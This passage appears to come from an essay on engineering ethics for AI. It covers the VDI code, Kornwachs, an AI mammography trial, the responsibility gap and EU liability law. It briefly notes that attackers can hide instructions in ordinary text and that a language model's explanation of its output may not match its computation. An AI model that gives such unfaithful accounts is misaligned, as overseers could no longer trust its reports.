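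In the 2021 code, the VDI made this clause the rule for value conflicts and stated that purpose in its opening words. It moved the priorities to clause 2.3, where it calls them a ranking recognised in universal ethics. It moved the prohibitions to clause 2.4, which also contains an explicit duty of precaution.

The VDI has also clearly raised the rank of the environment. In 2002 it placed nature's own rights below human needs. In 2021 it dropped that comparison and put environmental protection beside human rights, with both ahead of utility. It does not claim that nature has rights or comes before people, and it gives no rule for conflicts between human rights and environmental protection. If a government wants to clear a settlement to protect a wetland, the ranking does not settle the matter, because the residents' rights and the wetland are on the same level. The VDI also changed this ranking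 within twenty years, which makes it hard to describe as universally recognised.

Clause 2.2 is very close to Kornwachs's conservation principle, including the warning against leaving people without real options. Kornwachs wrote in 2004 that an ethics code "has been proposed" on the basis of his findings, and his note refers to the VDI's code. But he doesn't claim to have written the clause, and Kitano reports that Hubig, who worked on the code, connects it with his own idea of a provisional morality. By this Hubig means a morality that people use when their knowledge is uncertain and must be ready to revise. Kornwachs probably influenced the clause, but the wording may well be a joint product.

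The code's fixed ranking can stand beside VDI 3780, which deliberately has none, because the two documents have different purposes. VDI 3780 is meant to help people with different priorities talk to each other, whereas the code sets out what the profession expects of engineers. The ranking is far from complete. For example, it omits prosperity and does not compare health with personal development. The word "sufficient" leaves open how much safety is enough, and both versions of the code require engineers to work out the criteria in dialogue with the public. The ranking therefore works best as a limit on the weighing of values. It can rule out a profitable design that is not sufficiently safe, but it rarely shows which of the remaining designs is best.

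### Who should carry out the assessment

In *Technikbewertung* (1996), Hans Lenk and Matthias Maring called for priority rules before the VDI had a modern code. They suggested, for example, that avoiding harm should generally come before increasing benefits. They found the guideline's values too abstract for planning, and thought that working out how these values relate was necessary but could not settle a conflict between them. Settling one requires somebody to run a procedure such as voting, negotiation or regulated dispute.

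Lenk and Maring say that no single expert can assess a technology. They want several kinds of institution to do it, including firms, government bodies, universities and engineering associations, and they expect courts to need the same expertise. Assessment should also continue from planning until a product goes out of service, because a single assessment before launch would miss effects that appear only in use.

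The proposed division of labour follows Ropohl's principle of subsidiarity. Individual engineers and firms deal with the problems they can handle, and the state helps when a problem matters for the common good and they cannot solve it alone. This makes sense because most technical development takes place in industry, where the knowledge is. But firms also have the strongest interest in a favourable result.

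In the 1930s the American company Manville produced asbestos knowing that it was making its workers ill, and didn't tell them. Lenk and Maring use the case to argue that a company can remain morally responsible after its whole board has changed. The case also shows that a firm can estimate a consequence correctly and still hide it from the people who most need to know. Subsidiarity therefore requires outsiders who can find out what the firm knows before the firm decides that it needs help.

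### An example: AI-supported mammography

A large medical trial shows how much of an assessment good data can provide. The application that follows is an illustration and comes from neither Kornwachs nor the VDI. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast cancer screening images read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The workload figure comes from earlier interim results.

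| Value | What the trial found with AI | What these figures leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| Functioning | 80.5% of cancers detected at screening, against 73.8% without AI | Performance in other countries and with other equipment |
| Economic efficiency | 44% less reading workload for radiologists (interim result) | Cost of the system and of follow-up care |
| Prosperity | – | Effects on employment and health spending |
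| Safety | No more false alarms | Consequences of a system failure |
| Health | 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, not statistically significant | Whether fewer women die |
| Environmental quality | – | Energy and hardware |
| Personal development | – | Privacy; radiologists' skills |
| Quality of society | – | Transparency; patients' say in the matter |

Some entries could also fit under other values. A false alarm causes worry, for example, so it could come under health. The higher detection rate is good evidence that the system works as intended, but finding more cancers is a means of keeping women healthy. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a more direct measure of health, but the difference in that number may be due to chance.

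None of the results in the middle column conflict with one another. Radiologists found more cancers, raised no more false alarms and had less to read. The priority rules therefore don't apply yet, but an assessor who looked only at the trial could miss any conflict in the last column. Reducing radiologists' workload could conflict with maintaining their skills, for example, because people who read fewer images get less practice.

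The conservation principle makes this gap more important. Radiologists can answer for a diagnosis only if they can disagree with the system, and a hospital can switch the system off only if its doctors can still work without it. The trial compared two ways of screening, but it did not test how well the radiologists in the AI group would read images alone after several years.

Some evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The doctors may have come to rely on the system and searched less carefully without it.

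But the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Colonoscopy also differs from mammography in that the doctor has to steer an instrument and search a moving picture, while a radiologist reads still images and can go back to them. The Polish result is a good reason to test radiologists for loss of skill, but it doesn't show that they will lose it.

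Kornwachs's development paths help to decide how urgent such a test is. If AI-supported screening spreads slowly, many hospitals will keep reading images without it, and researchers can compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't. If it spreads at a normal pace, hospitals could still set aside some images for unaided reading. If it spreads fast, hospitals may cut radiologists' posts to achieve the 44% saving, and new doctors may never learn to read without help. Going back would then be slow and expensive, even if the system turned out to have a serious fault. Under clause 2.2, engineers should avoid this kind of practical constraint. A hospital could guard against it by having its radiologists read a fixed share of images unaided and checking their results every year, though it would lose part of the saving.

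## Who answers for automated and AI-based systems

A hospital can overrule its screening system or switch it off if its radiologists keep up their skills. With other systems, people may lose that option or never have it. Kornwachs began writing about this problem in the 2010s, and the VDI added rules on it to its code in 2021.

### Limits on what engineers should make

In the preface to the third edition of his book, Kornwachs asks whether people must limit what they make before they reach the limit of what they can make. In his talk in Konstanz in June 2018, he explained that nobody can design against physics or logic, and that some problems are too complex to compute. He also listed moral limits, which engineers are able to cross. For example, they should not violate the rights of the people affected or go against their own conscience.

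In the same slides, Kornwachs lists AI with nuclear weapons, climate change and environmental destruction as technology that destroys the conditions for making anything further. He gives no argument there, and AI is the least obvious item on the list. A nuclear war would destroy the factories and kill the people who work in them. AI might do something comparable in a catastrophe, or more slowly, by taking over so many decisions that people lose the ability to make them. The second reading is closer to his conservation principle. He also wants engineers to work on AI's effects on the labour market and create jobs that suit people's qualifications, so he is not simply against AI.

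He also asks what picture of human beings a product reveals. An autopilot reflects a view of the pilot as an actuator in a control loop, a part that carries out what the process requires. Autonomous robots reflect the idea that a person is a "meat machine" that engineers can copy, and strong AI reflects the idea that humans are an evolutionary model about to be discontinued. Kornwachs counts all three as technology that uses people as means. This judgment is rather harsh for the autopilot, which also relieves a tired pilot, though "actuator" is a good description of a supervisor who is only allowed to press "confirm".

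Kornwachs has also written about intelligent robots. *Recht und Ethik im digitalen Zeitalter*, Tinnefeld and Buchner's journal editorial introducing his article, reports his finding that gaps in responsibility can arise. It may no longer be possible to identify who is responsible, for example if nobody can control the system after it has started. According to the editorial, he therefore deals at length with the rules people should follow before they use AI. In their Hambach declaration, Germany's data protection authorities had already called for a clear attribution of responsibility for AI.

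His recent books, *KI und die Disruption der Arbeit* (Kornwachs, 2023) and its English version, *AI and the Reinvention of Work* (Kornwachs, 2024), are about work. According to the publisher's description, he uses scenarios to show a range of possible futures, including jobs with less routine and more freedom to define one's own tasks. He does not present them as predictions, and he rejects the idea that people are at the mercy of an unstoppable force. This is consistent with his older suspicion that interested parties like to disguise their interests as constraints that leave no alternative.

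### Bad theology and the singularity

The singularity is the idea that machines will improve themselves until they far surpass humans. Kornwachs calls it a fantasy of salvation, or "schlechte Theologie" (bad theology). In his summary, believers argue that technical systems already improve by learning, so one day they could reproduce themselves. They would then surpass human abilities and might become conscious, all within the lifetime of most of his readers.

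People can accept one of these claims without the others. Consciousness is the hardest to assess because there is no agreed test for it, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, because a machine could design a better machine without experiencing anything.

The claim about AI surpassing people has held up better than Kornwachs's tone suggests. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. That doesn't make them better than people at everything, but engineers can no longer simply dismiss the claim and have to ask which abilities a given system has.

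The claim about self-improvement can now also be tested empirically, because a company that uses AI to develop its next system can measure how much of the work the AI does and whether progress accelerates.

AI doing a large share of the work doesn't in itself mean faster progress. People may still direct most of the work, or each improvement may be harder to find than the last. For a runaway process, AI would have to take over most of the directing and keep finding improvements faster than they get harder to find.

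People can test this part of the idea, so "bad theology" describes it poorly. Kornwachs's criticism still applies to anyone who treats the outcome as certain and gives a date for it. For an engineer, the share of the work that people still steer is a more useful figure than a date. If that share falls quickly, fewer people will know how the next system came about, and it will be harder to say who answers for that system.

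### The AI clauses in the VDI's code

In the 1990s the VDI published *Künstliche Intelligenz: Leitvorstellungen und Verantwortbarkeit*, a report on the guiding ideas behind AI and whether people can take responsibility for it. The 2021 code sets out professional duties on the subject.

In clause 1.5, VDI accepts that people will delegate operational and even strategic decisions to autonomous AI-based systems, but insists that responsibility must ultimately stay with human beings. In practice, a company has to name somebody who answers for the system's decisions and has enough time, knowledge and authority to change them. A clerk who has to approve 400 automated decisions a day has too little time to do this and is responsible for them in little more than name.

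Engineers must also ensure that the decisions of AI systems are always *nachvollziehbar* (somebody can follow how they came about) and plausible. In clause 2.5 the VDI separately requires *Rückverfolgbarkeit*, which it translates as "traceability". The two requirements are easy to confuse, but one is much harder to meet than the other.

Engineers can trace a decision back if they store the input, the model version, the output and the name of the person who approved the decision. This requires money and storage space, but it's ordinary engineering. Understanding the decision is much harder with a neural network, which computes its output from the input using a very large number of numerical weights learned in training. Engineers can print out every weight and every multiplication and still not know why the system rejected a loan application.

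Some methods for finding out more highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result, and others change the input slightly to see whether the decision changes. Researchers can also study the inside of a network directly. But the resulting explanation is a simplified model of the network and may be wrong. A language model can also generate a fluent explanation of its output that does not match the computation. Taken literally, "always" would therefore keep large neural networks out of most decisions.

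It would also demand more of AI than engineers demand of other technology, since they often use technical rules whose causal law nobody knows. Like any such rule, an AI system may fail without warning. So a more workable reading of clause 1.5 is that engineers who can't explain a network's decisions should at least establish the conditions under which they have tested it, detect when it leaves those conditions, and then hand the decision to a person. This standard is weaker than the VDI's wording, and it may not be enough for a decision about somebody's liberty or livelihood.

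Plausibility is easier to check in some fields than in others. Suppose an AI tool designs a simple six-metre beam to carry 10 kilonewtons per metre. An engineer can calculate the greatest bending moment by hand (load times length squared, divided by eight) as 45 kilonewton-metres. If the tool gives 4.5, she knows something is wrong without understanding the network. But if the tool leaves out the snow load, which is 2 of the 10 kilonewtons per metre, it gives 36, which looks reasonable. She finds that mistake only if she also checks the assumptions. There is no such formula for a loan application or a medical image, so a reviewer may judge a result plausible largely because they expected it.

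The last part of clause 1.5 makes engineers jointly responsible for effects in the whole system or network, not just in the part they built. Kornwachs gives a reason for this in his chapter on failure, which draws on the American sociologist Charles Perrow's study of large accidents such as Three Mile Island. In Kornwachs's account, operators react wrongly to a technical fault, make it worse, and then react wrongly again. Nobody could find such a sequence by testing one component. An engineer who supplies an AI component should therefore ask what the neighbouring systems will do with a wrong output. It is much harder to say how far this duty extends when customers connect the component to systems its developers have never seen.

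In clause 2.5, the VDI names eight values that have a specific meaning for autonomous AI systems, in addition to the traditional ones from VDI 3780. These eight values apply to the interfaces between people, machines and the cloud. The VDI only lists them, so the measures and difficulties below are illustrations.

| Value | What an engineer can do | Where it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Show users the main factors behind a result | The explanation may not match the computation |
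| Transparency | Publish the purpose, data sources and known limits | Suppliers may keep data and models secret |
| Accountability | Name who answers for which decision | That person may be unable to intervene |
| Reliability | Test under real conditions and keep monitoring | Conditions change after the test |
| Safety | Build in independent limits and a safe state | Stopping can be dangerous, as on a motorway |
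| Data privacy | Collect little and delete early | Records for tracing decisions contain personal data |
| Cybersecurity | Restrict access and simulate attacks | Attackers can hide instructions in ordinary text |
| Fairness | Compare error rates between groups | Different measures of fairness can conflict |

Most of these are properties of a good system, whereas the older list also includes aims such as prosperity and health. A recruitment system could do well on all eight and still be a bad idea if it made work worse for everyone. The new values can also conflict, most obviously when engineers need detailed records to trace decisions but must delete them to protect privacy. The VDI does not rank the eight values. It justifies them by the engineer's duty of precaution, because so much about the development of these systems is uncertain.

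Clause 2.5 also demands that people not leave the production of knowledge to autonomous AI systems alone, and that AI merely support its users. The first demand is sensible in a laboratory, where somebody should repeat an AI system's experiment before building on it, but it is less clear in mathematics. An AI system can write a long proof and a conventional program can check every step, so people may know that a theorem is true before any of them understands why. The VDI doesn't specify whether this counts as leaving knowledge to AI alone. The second demand is hard to reconcile with clause 1.5, which allows people to delegate decisions. An emergency brake that acts before the driver can react does more than support the driver, and few people would want engineers to remove it.

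### The responsibility gap

People are normally held responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break this condition. With a conventional machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. But a machine that keeps learning in use can acquire behaviour that its manufacturer did not build in and its operator cannot predict, so blaming either of them seems unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what they do.

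The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn describes the same gap in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Roboterethik* (2019), where neither programmers nor users bear full responsibility. She draws three guidelines from her analysis: artificial systems should promote human self-determination, they should not decide over life and death, and people must always keep control and take responsibility. The first is close to the conservation principle. Following the third would close the gap, but it doesn't explain how to do so when a system works too fast for anyone to control.

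The gap in Kornwachs's table is in the column on side effects, which he left partly open. Learning systems make unexpected side effects more common. They also complicate the row on who is responsible, because many people contribute to a model, its training data and its use.

Holding the machine itself responsible conflicts with Kornwachs's definition, under which responsibility requires possible sanctions. It is hard to see what a fine or a prison sentence would mean for a program that owns nothing and exists in many copies. This is a stronger reason than the one researchers gave in LMU Munich's *KI Lectures* series (2021), where they rejected machine responsibility because algorithms control AI. That reason alone is not decisive, since a critic could reply that brains follow natural laws.

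A stronger reply to Matthias is that people rarely need to foresee the exact event to be responsible for it. The developer of a delivery robot that learns may not foresee that it will turn into a particular playground, but she knows that it may behave in ways she hasn't tested, among people who never agreed to take part. She is responsible for releasing it under those conditions, for the speed limit she gave it and for the missing stop button. This also fits Kornwachs's emphasis on setting rules before use. If nobody can control a system after it starts, the person who starts it makes the last human decision, and that decision should be well founded.

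German law has long treated pet dogs, which also learn, in a similar way. The owner is liable for the damage a dog does even if the owner was careful and the dog had never bitten anyone. This liability without blame compensates the victim and gives the owner a reason to take care. For automated driving, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a volume from iit, a Berlin institute for innovation research, reports that a 2017 European Parliament resolution called for compulsory insurance and an additional fund. People hurt by a self-learning car would then have a chance of compensation even if no one can show who made the mistake.

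Money doesn't settle the moral question, though. If a careful developer tested a system thoroughly, limited what it could do and was still surprised by an accident, it may be right to blame nobody, as people already accept after some accidents with ordinary machines. AI is different because the same model can run in thousands of places, so the same accident can happen again soon afterwards. Since a repeat would no longer be a surprise, the developer is plainly responsible for finding out about the first accident, warning the other users and correcting the system. This duty was also at issue in Ford's slow recall.

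### Human oversight and liability in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more modest than the VDI's code. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice problems, remain aware of the human tendency to trust machines too much, disregard or override the system's output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

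These duties depend on the risk and the context. Providers must also enable the automatic recording of events, and people affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rules don't require anyone to follow every step inside a network, so an engineer can comply with the Act and still not meet clause 1.5 as the VDI wrote it.

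The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Most of its duties for high-risk AI systems were set to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for areas such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

For people who have already been injured, the new Product Liability Directive matters more than oversight. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.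 Germany's federal cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 that would replace the Product Liability Act of 1989.

The directive addresses part of Matthias's argument. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective, and according to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. But manufacturers can normally escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology. German law has long included this defence.

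This produces a fairly clear legal rule for Kornwachs's question about surprises. A manufacturer usually has to pay for a surprise that somebody could have discovered, even if the manufacturer did not, but may not be liable for one that nobody could have discovered. If the manufacturer still controls the product through updates, the relevant period can continue after the sale and grow with each update. It is uncertain how this rule will apply to neural networks. They are widely known to be at risk of failing on unfamiliar inputs, and a court will have to decide whether that knowledge makes a particular failure discoverable.

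The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects has to rely on other laws. It also does not count buildings as products, which matters to the engineers who design them.

### The engineer's signature

The Bundesingenieurkammer, Germany's Federal Chamber of Engineers, argues in *Verantwortung von Ingenieurinnen und Ingenieuren im Zeitalter Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) that the old rules still apply to those engineers. The chamber welcomes AI as a powerful tool for quickly comparing many designs and finding the most economical one. But engineers who sign the planning documents vouch for the documents' quality and are liable to the client. They have to check that AI results are plausible and fit the real conditions on site.

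The engineer's signature is the simplest answer to who is responsible, and it works quite well for a building. The client knows whom to sue, the engineer has insurance, and the structure doesn't change while someone checks the calculations. The signature also identifies a person who can be held responsible, the subject Kornwachs feared might disappear.

It does so by putting a large burden on one person. If a software company has hidden a weakness in its tool, the client can still seek compensation from the engineer first, who then has to recover the money from the company if the contract allows it. If an engineering office buys an AI tool to save time and then leaves its staff no time for checking, the engineer's signature makes her liable for a judgement she had no real opportunity to form, and she comes close to being the actuator in Kornwachs's control loop.

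The Bundesingenieurkammer wants more training in AI and continued training in basic engineering, since an engineer can recognise an implausible result only if she knows roughly what to expect. But training won't help if the deadline is too short for checking. An office that takes the engineer's signature seriously would have to include the hours for checking in its price and allow her to refuse to sign.
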